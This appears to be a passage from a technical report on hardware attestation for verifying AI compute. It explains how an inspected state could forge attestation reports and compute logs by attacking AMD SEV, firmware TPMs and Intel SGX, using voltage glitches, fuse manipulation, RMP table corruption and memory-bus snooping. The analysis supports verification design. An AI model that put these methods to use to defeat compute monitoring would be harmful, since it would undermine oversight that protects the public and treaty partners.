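Early versions of SEV signed their attestations with a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The Secure Processor derives this key from a 32-byte secret stored in fuses, microscopic switches that can be set only once. The researchers' program read out the secret on all three processors, which let them compute each chip's CEK on an ordinary computer. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the stolen keys and published the signatures, which anyone could check against the public keys on AMD's servers. The CEK never changes, and AMD cannot revoke it. Buhren had helped extract CEKs from Zen 1 processors in 2019 through a firmware bug. AMD could fix the bug, but the stolen keys would still work.

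The same access also let the researchers change the firmware of a genuine chip. On the Zen 2 processor, they installed SEV firmware that ignored a virtual machine's ban on debugging, which allowed the host to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The altered firmware did not change the virtual machine's measurement, so its attestation still passed. That would be more useful to an inspected state than the decryption, since it gains little by reading its own data. Because SEV firmware also computes the measurement, a state that can rewrite the firmware could make it report the hash of approved logging software while something else runs, and the genuine chip would sign the false report. The 2021 team did not build this version. It would require a successful glitch at every startup, with the microcontroller still inside the server, whereas stealing the key requires only one success per chip.

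AMD acknowledged the findings to the researchers but gave them no official statement about the attack. Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports that AMD said publicly that this was not a remote attack. Buhren replied that an attacker can buy a processor, extract its key at home, and use the key to pass off another computer as a genuine AMD host, without tampering with any machine in the data center.

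That shortcut works against a cloud customer who accepts any genuine AMD chip. A verifier with a list of the processors in a particular data center would reject a key from a chip bought elsewhere, so the state would have to extract keys from the listed chips. This is not a great obstacle, because EPYC processors sit in sockets. Buhren and Krachenfels attacked all three of their processors on the same motherboard. Technicians could take a processor out of its server, extract its key on a test board, and put it back, leaving no sign of soldering on the server's own motherboard.

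### From attestation keys to the firmware TPM

The 2021 paper covered only SEV, but AMD's firmware TPM depends on the same Secure Processor. AMD's August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, credits Hans Niklas Jacob, Christian Werling, Robert Buhren and Jean-Pierre Seifert with applying the glitch to the TPM. Their attack is called faulTPM.

The restoration attacks described earlier had to copy the firmware TPM's entire encrypted state, because the owner could neither read nor edit it. The keys that protect this state are derived from a secret unique to each processor, and faulTPM extracts enough of the derivation to rebuild the keys on a laptop.

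On Zen 2 and earlier processors, the researchers recovered the secret itself, which AMD had made unreadable. The chip's encryption unit would still use the secret as a key, and it did not require a key to start at a fixed position in memory. The researchers could therefore have it encrypt with a key made of 15 bytes they knew and one byte of the secret. They compared the result with the 256 possible results to identify the unknown byte, then shifted the key's position by one byte and repeated the process. Recovering 16 bytes this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 comparisons, while guessing all 16 at once could take 2¹²⁸. AMD blocked this method on Zen 3, so the researchers had the chip perform the first step of the derivation and used the output in place of the secret.

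"faulTPM: Exposing AMD fTPMs' Deepest Secrets" describes tests on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop motherboard with two different processors, but not on servers. The equipment cost less than $200, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours for an unfamiliar machine. Once they had a processor's secret, they never had to glitch that processor again, and they could copy the flash chip and decrypt the TPM's contents in about 15 minutes.

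The attack exposed everything the TPM had stored, regardless of the PIN or register values meant to protect it. The researchers demonstrated this by unlocking BitLocker disks. They did not forge a quote, but a TPM protects its private attestation key no better than its other keys. A state that copied the attestation key could sign any register values on any computer, without resetting the TPM or tampering with a bus.

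The attack also extends the method of resetting counters described in the previous section, because someone who has the keys to the saved state can edit it, not just restore an old copy. A government could then set a counter to match a log it had fabricated.

In its bulletin, AMD rates the flaw as high severity and lists Ryzen and Athlon processors based on Zen 1, 2 and 3 as affected. It offers no change to the chips themselves, but says a separate security controller could mitigate the flaw on computers that have one, and asks computer makers to investigate. AMD excludes physical attacks from the protection these products are meant to offer. It believes the method works only on "individual units and with prolonged physical access", both of which an inspected state has.

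Newer chips may also be vulnerable to this type of fault. AMD's *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025) concerns voltage fault injection on a Ryzen 8600G, a desktop processor from the later Zen 4 generation. Such an attack could make faulTPM possible on that chip too. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model.

### A key that changes with the firmware

With SEV-SNP, AMD replaced the fixed CEK with the VCEK, a key that depends on both the chip and the firmware version. AMD intended this to let a firmware update make stolen keys useless. If an attacker exploits a bug in old firmware to steal its key, the verifier can require newer firmware, which signs with a different key.

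AMD builds this from a one-way chain of hashes. Every chip has a root seed in its fuses, and every security-relevant firmware release has a version number between 0 and 255. Imagine that the numbers run only from 0 to 5. The root seed is s₅, and each lower value is the hash of the one above it:

s₄ = H(s₅)

s₃ = H(s₄)

s₂ = H(s₃)

and so on down to s₀. When the chip loads version 3, the ROM code hashes the root seed twice to reach s₃, prepares the version 3 secrets from it, and blocks access to the root seed until the next restart.

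An attacker who takes over version 3 can obtain its key. The attacker can also hash forward to get the keys for versions 2, 1 and 0, which AMD allows deliberately because some operators need to report an older version. But the key for version 4 depends on s₄, and computing s₄ from s₃ would require inverting the hash function. Once AMD has fixed the bug in version 4 and the verifier refuses anything older, the stolen secrets are useless.

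The real chain uses SHA-384, a longer relative of SHA-256, and covers several components, including the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode (the low-level instructions that control them). After finishing with one component, the chip puts a block of zeros in front of the result and hashes it again to start the next chain:

t₅ = H(zeros || s₃)

If the second component is at version 4, the chip hashes t₅ once to get t₄. The extra zeros keep the two chains separate, so nobody can turn a value from one into a higher value in the other. The chip converts the final result into the VCEK. A verifier sends AMD's server the chip's identifier and the version numbers in the report, and gets back a certificate for that combination.

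This design stops an attacker who can only exploit old firmware, but not one who can falsify the version number. The number is in the header of the firmware file, and AMD's signature normally prevents anyone from changing it. In the 2021 attack, however, the Secure Processor had already accepted the attackers' key, so they could sign a program with any version number, and they chose 255.

In the small example, this is like labelling a program version 5. The ROM code applies no hashes to the root seed before preparing the program's secrets, and gives the program t₅ = H(zeros || s₅) along with s₄. Anyone with those two values can compute the keys for every version from 0 to 5. Buhren and Krachenfels did this on their Zen 3 processor and derived its VCEK for every possible combination of firmware versions. A state with the same secrets could sign a report listing next year's firmware, using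 the key that AMD will certify for it, so requiring the latest update doesn't protect the verifier.

Buhren and Krachenfels proposed mixing a hash of the firmware into the derivation in place of the version label. A malicious program would then receive secrets unique to it, which AMD would never have certified. But every harmless update would also produce a new key, and operators could no longer report older versions.

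### Extracting the root seed by software alone

Until 2026, the publicly known method of extracting these secrets on Zen 3 required a glitch. In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which describes how they extracted the root seed of an AMD EPYC 7413 without opening the machine. The processor belongs to Milan, the Zen 3 server series and the first to support SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor and then get from an old firmware version's secrets to the root seed.

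The first step is called MilanLaunchy. AMD encrypted some of the early firmware for Milan, and its signature covered the encrypted file but not the decrypted program. Anyone who could change the decryption key could therefore turn a correctly signed file into a different program. The chip checks that key's authenticity, but with a secret that is identical in every Milan processor, so an attacker who obtains it from one chip can use it on all of them.

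Decrypting a file with the wrong key normally produces garbage. Shen and Qin needed to control only the first decrypted instruction, which could jump to code they had already placed in the Secure Processor's memory. An instruction is 32 bits long, so trying about 2³² keys finds one that produces the right jump. This search took a few minutes on average, whereas controlling two instructions would have taken about 2⁶⁴ tries, which is far too many. Unlike the 2021 glitch, this method lets the rest of the server start normally, and software on the main cores can collect the results.

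The version chain worked as AMD intended against this first step. The flaw is in the ROM code, but exploiting it requires the oldest firmware, which has the lowest version number, so the attackers obtained only the secrets for that version. AMD had known of the flaw since 2021, and in response it had raised the version number and stopped distributing encrypted firmware. It could not change the ROM code, and Milan cannot reject an old bootloader, so the owner can always go back to the old firmware. Doing so does not by itself produce the keys of newer firmware.

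The second step, BadFuse, gets around that limit. Soon after startup, the ROM code blocks all reading of the fuses that hold the root seed, but Shen and Qin discovered that it does not block writing to them. They found two ways to exploit this.

One way uses a feature that AMD had not documented. Milan chips have spare fuses that can be burned with the hash of a custom public key, which then replaces AMD's key. The researchers could burn in the hash of their own key and sign a program labeled 255. The Secure Processor would accept the program without a voltage glitch, and the program would receive the same secrets as in the 2021 attack.

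The other method recovers the root seed one bit at a time. Burning a fuse turns a 0 into a 1 and leaves a 1 unchanged. The attacker burns the first bit of the seed, restarts the server, and checks whether the VCEK has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. The attacker then repeats this for each remaining bit. The seed has 256 bits, so recovering it takes 256 restarts, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each. AMD had designed error checks for these fuses that should have exposed the tampering, but the checks were switched off.

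Both methods leave permanent traces in the chip. The bit-by-bit method ends with every bit of the stored seed set to 1, so the chip's VCEK no longer matches the certificate AMD issued. Only someone who recorded the original seed can still produce valid signatures for that chip. The state can, so a remote verifier would notice nothing. An inspector who had the chip outside the state's control, and could make its Secure Processor sign a report with genuine AMD firmware, should be able to expose the alteration.

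For a state with many Milan servers, the software route is probably more useful than the glitch. It needs no soldering or test bench, since an administrator can load the old firmware through the server's remote management controller, and the same program could run on a thousand servers at once. The state could also forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released, so requiring newer firmware on the same chips would not restore trust in them.

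*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates the full attack only on Milan. The Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors contain the same flawed ROM code but do not use a VCEK. The researchers compared firmware checks and found that the signature on Zen 1 covers the decrypted program, while Zen 4 and Zen 5 add a signed hash of it. MilanLaunchy therefore fails on all three. This does not show whether the fuses on newer chips are also writable, which would matter if an attacker found another way to run code on those chips.

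Shen and Qin reported the first step, MilanLaunchy, to AMD in January 2026 and the second, BadFuse, in April. AMD's 12 May notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls the first step "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it does not work on modern firmware. In a reply printed in Shen and Qin's paper, AMD said that BadFuse required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy first.

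That reasoning is weak when the attacker owns the server. The 2021 fix let a verifier tell old firmware from new by the key that signed the report, but it did not stop anyone from running the old firmware. BadFuse gives the attacker the new firmware's keys, so the verifier can no longer tell them apart. AMD is right that modern firmware blocks the first step, but the state can load old firmware to extract the seed and install the modern version afterward.

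AMD has responded more actively to another of Shen's findings. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, describes flaws that could let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers this outside its threat model, but in November 2025 it began releasing fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which run from Milan to Zen 5. The bulletin does not mention stolen keys. However, every extraction of AMD's secrets described above began with code execution, so the newest servers cannot be presumed safe from a laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret.

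### Voltage faults against Intel's SGX

Intel's attestation code runs in enclaves on the main cores, and researchers have used voltage faults to attack programs in enclaves. These faults usually corrupt a calculation instead of skipping a check. If the calculation uses a secret key, the wrong result can reveal the key.

The classic example is RSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on keeping two prime numbers, p and q, secret while publishing their product N. (This p is unrelated to the probability above.) To save time, many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one using p and one using q, and combine them. A fault in the second half produces a signature that is correct with respect to p but not q, which is enough to factor N into p and q.

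In a small example, p = 11, q = 17 and N = 187, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by N. For the message 2, the correct signature is 161. A fault in the half of the calculation that uses 17 might give 128 instead. Cubing 128 leaves a remainder of 134 instead of 2. The difference is 132, and the largest number that divides both 132 and 187 is 11, so one bad signature reveals a secret prime. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but a computer can still find the common divisor quickly.

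Plundervolt, which Kit Murdock and colleagues published in 2020, produced such faults without extra hardware. Intel processors let privileged software adjust their voltage, and lowering it at the right moment caused errors inside SGX enclaves, even though the software could not read the enclaves' memory. Buhren and Krachenfels, reviewing earlier work, note that software attacks of this kind broke SGX's guarantee that nobody outside an enclave can interfere with its calculations, and recovered keys from cryptographic operations inside. Updates have since closed the software interface that Plundervolt used.

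VoltPillager, by Zitai Chen and colleagues in 2021, reproduced the effect on updated machines. They soldered wires to the connection between the processor and its voltage regulator and sent commands directly to the regulator, with more precise timing than was possible through software. Closing the software interface doesn't prevent this attack, because the commands never pass through it. Buhren and Krachenfels based their equipment on the VoltPillager setup.

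Neither team reported extracting Intel's attestation key or the PCK that certifies it. They recovered keys that ordinary enclave programs were using, which would help a state only if a logging program kept its own signing key in an enclave. A fault could also make a logging program record something false, but causing a particular false entry is harder than causing just any error.

Part of the difference from AMD is when the attacker can inject the fault. The Secure Processor runs its check at the very start of boot, so a crash delays the attacker by about three seconds. An enclave runs only after the operating system has loaded, and a crash can mean waiting for the whole server to restart. If a fault against an enclave succeeded as rarely as the one on Zen 3, and every failure required a five-minute restart, the average wait would be 776 × 5 minutes, or about 2.7 days. A state could spend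 that long on a server, but a thief or a dishonest technician would rarely have the chance.

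## Attacks that need only control of the server's software

A voltage glitch requires a technician and some wiring at each machine. A state that runs its own data center controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS (the startup firmware). An attack that uses only this software, such as the 2026 extraction of AMD's root seed, can run on every server at once. It leaves no soldering for an inspector to find, and the state can usually restore the original software before a visit. Researchers have used software attacks to steal Intel's attestation keys and, since 2025, to make genuine AMD processors sign false measurements.

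### How a processor leaks its data

A processor takes roughly a hundred nanoseconds to fetch data from main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that it can read in a few nanoseconds. Any program can time its own reads, and a fast read shows that the data was already in the cache. When two programs share a cache, one can therefore work out which addresses the other has used, but not what those addresses hold.

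Speculative execution can expose the contents too. While a slow step such as a permission check is still running, a processor carries on with the next instructions. If the check fails, the processor discards their results but does not undo their effect on the cache.

Suppose a forbidden byte has the value 83. The attacker sets aside 256 blocks of memory, makes sure none is in the cache, and tries to read the byte. The next instruction uses the byte's value to choose a block, so the processor loads block 83. The permission check then fails and the processor cancels both instructions, but block 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each block, finds that block 83 is the fastest, and moves on to the next byte.

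Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the caches hold unencrypted data.

### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, applied this method to SGX. The operating system maintains the tables that translate a program's addresses into locations in memory, even for enclaves. It can mark any page of memory as absent, and a read from that page should then fail. On the affected Intel processors, the read did eventually fail, but the processor first looked in the cache nearest the core and passed on whatever it found there, without checking whether the data belonged to an enclave.

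An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore mark an enclave's page as absent and read it through the cache. Intel provides an instruction that reloads an enclave's page after the system has moved it out of memory, and running that instruction put the decrypted page in the cache. This let the researchers read an enclave's memory page by page without running the enclave.

They used this on Intel's own enclaves and extracted the attestation key from the Quoting Enclave. They then forged remote quotes with contents they chose. They also extracted the key of the Launch Enclave, which then controlled which enclaves could run, and used it to start enclaves that Intel had not approved.

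The attestation key belonged to an older Intel scheme called EPID, in which a quote showed that some processor in a large group had signed it, but not which one. Intel designed it this way to protect PC owners' privacy, but anyone who stole one key could impersonate any machine in its group. The researchers estimated that millions of devices were affected. Intel's current scheme gives each machine its own PCK, so a state would have to steal a key from every server whose records it wanted to falsify, which it could do with a software attack by running the same program on each server.

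Intel patched Foreshadow, but in 2020 Stephan van Schaik and colleagues extracted attestation keys again with an attack called SGAxe. It used a newer leak, CacheOut, which forced data out of the cache and into an internal buffer that the attacker could read speculatively. The Quoting Enclave kept its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives for that enclave alone. The researchers captured the sealing key and decrypted the file. Intel still classed the machine, which had its latest updates, as trustworthy, so quotes signed with the stolen key passed as genuine. The team demonstrated this with a Twitter account that signed quotes for the public.

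Intel has fixed these leaks, but its signing code still runs on the main cores, so another leak of the same type could expose the keys again.

### TCB recovery

Intel's remedy is called TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is everything that has to work correctly for a quote to mean anything, including the processor, its microcode and Intel's signing enclaves. Recovery has three stages:

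1. Intel releases a patch with a higher security version number.
2. The patched machine derives new keys from its root secret and the new version number, and Intel certifies the new PCK. As with AMD's VCEK, a machine running the old version cannot compute the new key.
3. Intel publishes a signed list that marks the old version as out of date, and verifiers check each quote against the list.

This restores trust without replacing any chips, as long as nobody has extracted the root secret. It also depends on how quickly the third stage follows the discovery of a flaw and whether verifiers act on the list.

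In "SGX.Fail" (2022), van Schaik and colleagues found that vulnerable machines stayed trusted long after their flaws became public. Most owners get patches through BIOS updates from computer makers, which can take months, and a service that rejects unpatched machines loses customers.

Van Schaik's team used Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep transactions private, as its main example. On 9 August 2022, other researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw through which privileged software could read leftover enclave data. Van Schaik's team was still able to register a vulnerable machine with the network and extract a master key that could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. When the team alerted the developers in early October, Intel had not yet completed TCB recovery for the flaw. The team also extracted keys for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs from PowerDVD,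 a video player that relied on SGX.

An arms-control verifier could be stricter than a blockchain that wants new members, since it would have a fixed list of servers and could set a deadline for updates. But operators of large data centers need time to test an update and restart their machines, and even a fairly short deadline leaves time to cheat. In the earlier example, each GPU did 10¹⁵ operations a second and the threshold was 10²⁴ operations. If the state had 60 days to install a patch, 193 GPUs could reach the threshold before the deadline. With eight GPUs per server, the state would need to attack 25 servers, which is hardly more work than attacking one when the attack uses only software.

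### The table that protects AMD's virtual machines

Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting a virtual machine's memory or swapping its pages. SEV-SNP therefore adds the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists the owner and access permissions of every memory page. The processor checks this table before it allows a write.

Each entry takes 16 bytes and covers a page of 4,096 bytes. A server with 4 terabytes of memory therefore needs a table of about 16 gigabytes, which is far too big to keep inside the processor. AMD stores the table in main memory, where some of its own entries protect the pages that hold it.

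Schlüter and Shinde (2025) point out in *RMPocalypse* that the table cannot protect itself at startup until it has been filled in. AMD has the Secure Processor fill it in, and the Secure Processor is supposed to keep the main cores away from the table in the meantime.

AMD's design used two barriers for this. The first was meant to stop the main cores from writing to the table at all, and the second blocked their writes at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde found that the first barrier did not work. A core could write a false entry into its own cache, where it stayed while the second barrier kept it out of main memory. Once the Secure Processor finished and lifted the second barrier, the false entry moved from the cache to main memory and replaced the correct one.

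An attacker can take over the whole table with one false entry. Each page of the table holds 256 entries, and the table contains an entry that covers the page it is on. If the attacker changes that entry to allow writing, the other entries on the page become writable too. Those entries cover neighboring pages of the table, so the attacker can make those pages writable next, and then do the same to the rest of the table.

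### From a corrupted table to a false measurement

For each protected virtual machine, the Secure Processor keeps a page of records in main memory, including the launch digest that will appear in attestation reports. It encrypts this page but adds no check value, relying on the RMP to keep the hypervisor from altering it. It also uses the same encryption key until the server restarts.

With the RMP open, an inspected state could start the approved logging software in a virtual machine and copy the encrypted digest from its records. It would then start an altered version of the software and overwrite that version's digest with the copy. When the verifier sends a nonce, the Secure Processor decrypts the copied digest and signs the approved value with the real VCEK. As with the TPM reset, a genuine chip has signed a false statement about which software is running, and the state has not learned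 the VCEK or the key that encrypts the digest.

Schlüter and Shinde demonstrated this forgery. They confirmed the underlying flaw on the EPYC 7313 (Zen 3), 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) server processors.

They also showed how to attack a virtual machine that had started without tampering. The records page contains a bit that controls whether the hypervisor may debug the virtual machine. The researchers could not choose what the page decrypted to, but scrambling the right part of it had an even chance of turning debugging on. Ten tries, which took at most 7.2 milliseconds, therefore had a 99.9% chance of success (1 − (1/2)¹⁰). With debugging on, the hypervisor could read and write all the virtual machine's memory.

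Being able to write to memory matters more to a state than being able to read it. The state could let approved logging software start normally and pass attestation, then change the log entries in memory before the software hashes them. The measurement would still correctly identify the approved software, even though the log was false.

### Fabricked and Mior

According to a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD described RMPocalypse as a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which two parts of a system act, and released fixes. Researchers at ETH Zurich, where Schlüter and Shinde work, then found other ways to corrupt the same table.

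*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the network inside the processor that carries data between its cores, main memory and devices such as graphics cards. The Secure Processor sets and locks the network's routing rules for memory. The BIOS sets a separate set of rules for devices and is then supposed to request a lock on them, but the Secure Processor did not check whether the BIOS had done so.

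An altered BIOS could therefore leave the device rules open. The researchers found that this endangered the RMP, even though it is in main memory, because the network checked the device rules first when the Secure Processor wrote to memory. They added a device rule covering the RMP's addresses, which sent the Secure Processor's writes to a destination where nothing received them. The Secure Processor reported a successful start, but the RMP still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

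The forged measurement worked every time on the EPYC 9135. In 1,006 trials, the debugging attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds to gain access.

Some motherboards accept only BIOS software signed by their manufacturer, which would hinder an ordinary customer from modifying the BIOS. Schlüter and colleagues note that SEV-SNP does not interact with these protections, and that large cloud companies often have their own motherboards. A state could order boards that accept its BIOS. The SEV-SNP report would not reveal the change, because AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted and SEV-SNP does not verify it. A verifier could also ask for a TPM quote covering the BIOS, but the state could falsify the quote with the resets and interposers described earlier.

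Mior, made public in November 2026, is the latest attack on the table and, like Fabricked, requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the ETH Zurich team's own summary, describes sending the Secure Processor's writes to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the device was a graphics card. The team believes the Secure Processor now reads its values back to check them, so discarding its writes would fail. The card stored the values and returned them, and startup finished without an error, but the Secure Processor had never filled in part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself.

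The team tested Mior on one chip, an EPYC 9135. In two test runs totaling 1,000 attempts, they turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and read and wrote its memory every time. In a separate test, not counted among those attempts, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, an optional feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's memory even in encrypted form.

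The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may be vulnerable, but they had no machine with either processor whose BIOS they could change. The attack requires an extra device, but this would not stop a state from attacking an AI server, which already contains graphics processors.

AMD lists 12 August 2026 as the date of its SEV firmware fix for Mior. As of November, it planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in December. Server owners have to get the BIOS update from those makers.

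Other parts of AMD's design have also failed. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) stopped the Secure Processor from seeing what was in the main cores' caches, and could then read and write memory inside a fully attested virtual machine. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* explains that the Secure Processor could copy out-of-date data from main memory and lose the virtual machine's latest changes. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues attacked the part of AMD's cores that tracks the stack, the area of memory where a program stores its place and temporary values.

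### Skyfall

Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, reads data but does not change it. An AMD cache has several slots that could hold a given piece of data. To save time, the processor guesses the slot from a short hash of the data's address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of a secret's address, and the processor briefly works with the secret instead.

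Researchers already knew of such collisions between the addresses programs use. *SKYFALL* showed that they also occur with the physical addresses the processor uses internally, which let attackers target more protected data. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor skips the usual cleanup and leaves the part of the machine's saved state that it had already loaded in the cache.

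The Hacker News reports that the team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered saved register values (registers hold the data a processor core is working on) and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The team had altered the machine to pause while the key was in its registers. In a real attack, they say, the hypervisor could pause at the same point by running the virtual machine one step at a time.

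None of this produces a false attestation report, so it would help a state forge records only if the logging software kept its own signing key in the virtual machine. Skyfall also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates, which could help a well-funded laboratory search for flaws that outsiders have not found. AMD dates its microcode fix to 12 August 2026 and planned to supply the platform firmware in November.

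### Whether patches solve the problem

Patches help a verifier who insists on current firmware. None of the published attacks on the RMP reveals the secret from which the VCEK is derived, so a vulnerable chip still signs with the key for the firmware it is running. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum version numbers a verifier should accept. A state that reinstalls older firmware would fail that check, except on Milan processors whose root seed it has extracted.

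Requiring new firmware does not help with records the state has already signed. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first server fix, for the EPYC 9005 series, 115 days later, on 26 November, and fixes for the other affected server series by 15 December. Until that first release, even the strictest verifier had no fixed firmware to require. AMD did not explain publicly what the update was for until it published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, 139 days after the first fix.

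Suppose a state forged its log in September 2025 and installed the fix in November. Genuine logging software would continue the hash chain from a false head, and every later signature would cover the invented entries. When the verifier learned of the flaw in April, it could discard all the records signed under the old firmware, but it would then have no evidence for those months, and an honest state could not prove its innocence from the signatures alone.

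The inspected state may also learn about flaws before others do. Schlüter and colleagues observe that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to hear of a flaw before their clients so they can install the patch. A government with its own cloud companies or server makers could get the same early notice. Its engineers could also compare new firmware with old to see what had changed, then exploit the flaw on servers not yet due for an update.

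The TPM has had a similar weakness. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers flaws in TPM code published by the Trusted Computing Group, including a timing leak that could let someone with administrator rights decrypt messages meant only for the TPM. Certificate authorities use such messages to check that a new attestation key is inside a TPM, so an attacker who can decrypt them could obtain a certificate for a key kept outside one. TechSpot reported that updates had been available for months before AMD published its bulletin.

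Flaws that only the state knows about are even harder to deal with. Mior, for example, is separate from Fabricked and works on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix. If a state had discovered Mior in 2025, it could have installed AMD's November update on its EPYC 9005 servers, satisfied a verifier who demanded the newest version, and kept forging measurements until August 2026, more than eight months later.

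A secret flaw should also last longer in this role than in espionage. A spy agency that uses one to break into a foreign network risks leaving traces that the victim can study and report to the manufacturer. A state forging its own records uses the flaw only on machines it owns, and the verifier receives only a valid signature. The flaw remains useful until someone else finds it, an unrelated change removes it, or the state has to replace its chips. A state with two or three flaws in reserve could continue forging records after losing one.

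Many flaws seem to remain undiscovered. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in the advisories Intel and AMD published in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Most flaws in such a list would not help anyone forge an attestation. But a small university group found several separate ways to defeat SEV-SNP in about two years. A state could assign many more people to the work and would have no reason to publish what they found.

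Fewer comparable attacks on Intel's startup process are public, but that is weak evidence that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues had meant to examine Intel too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it had published source code and documentation. Google's Project Zero found no weakness in TDX against a malicious BIOS, but said the lack of specifications and source code was an obstacle to its review. A government might obtain that material through its intelligence services or its influence over suppliers. TDX reports can also be forged with hardware, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* using a small circuit board on the memory bus.

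## Reading encrypted memory traffic to recover Intel's signing keys

A circuit board on the memory bus can also copy the traffic without changing it. On an Intel server, that is enough to steal a signing key, because Intel's signing enclaves run on the main cores and keep their working data in main memory. The data leaves the processor encrypted with a cipher that nobody has broken, but in 2025 researchers recovered signing keys by recognizing ciphertexts they had seen before, even on a machine that Intel listed as fully up to date.

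### Why Intel gave up the stronger protection

The first version of SGX, built for PCs, would have resisted this attack. Its memory encryption engine kept a counter for each block of protected memory and incremented it at every write. The encryption used this counter as an input, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. The engine also stored a check value with the data to detect altered blocks.

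The counters needed protection too, because an attacker who restored old data along with its old counter could have passed the data off as current. There were too many counters to keep inside the processor. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the engine arranged them in a tree, with the top level in the processor and the rest in main memory. Each level protected the one below it, so the processor could check any block by following the tree up to a value that nobody outside the chip could alter.

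The largest protected area that Lee and colleagues found on any Intel processor was 128 MB. Programs could use 93.5 MB of it, and the tree and other bookkeeping took up the remaining 34.5 MB, or 27%. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for early SGX higher, at 512 MB, which is still tiny for a server.

Intel's engineers explained their decision in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which the company first published in March 2021. They write that customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, when Intel had expected only small pieces of code. Intel could protect more memory in two ways. Storing more counters on the chip would expand the protected area only in proportion to their number. Adding a level to the tree would multiply the area by eight, but the processor would then have to fetch and check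 more counters when it read from memory.

A terabyte is 8,192 times as large as 128 MB. Each added level of the tree multiplies the protected area by eight, so it would need five more levels, since four would multiply the area by only 4,096. Caching recently used counters recovers some of the lost speed, but Intel decided this was not enough and removed the tree from its server processors. Encryption now adds only a small delay to each memory access, and enclaves can use up to a terabyte.

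Intel acknowledged the limits on physical protection described earlier in its 2021 paper, including that secrecy holds only against someone who sees the encrypted data once. The paper appeared more than four years before anyone published a key stolen by exploiting this weakness.

The same paper describes a safeguard against software that tries to read the ciphertext. The server marks each line of enclave memory with an extra bit, and ordinary software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. This does not stop a device attached to the memory wires, which reads the data directly instead of requesting it through the processor.

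### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

The replacement is AES-XTS, a way of using the standard AES cipher that Intel (2022) describes as typical of storage devices such as disks. It has three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Because the formula includes the address, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, and an encrypted block moved to another address decrypts to garbage. But the formula includes nothing that changes with each write, and the key stays the same while the server is running, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

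The table below shows three writes to one address, with invented values much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what a scheme with counters might produce.

| Write | Data | AES-XTS ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0000 | 8C1F | 8C1F |
| Second | FFFF | 37A2 | 37A2 |
| Third | 0000 | 8C1F | D09B |

Someone watching the wires sees only the ciphertexts. With AES-XTS, the observer can tell that the first and third writes contained the same data. An observer who also knows that the first write was all zeros can therefore read the third without the key. Each further value the observer identifies adds an entry to a dictionary for that address.

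Intel also describes a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary" for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 random bytes can take 2¹²⁸ values, too many to list. A private key stored in memory is random, so a dictionary cannot reveal it directly. But ordinary signing code creates memory locations that only ever hold one of 16 known values, and a dictionary with 16 entries covers all of them.

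*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article from October 2025, says deterministic encryption made three attacks possible that autumn: WireTap and TEE.fail, which only read the memory traffic, and Battering RAM, which altered it.

### How a table lookup exposes a signature's secret number

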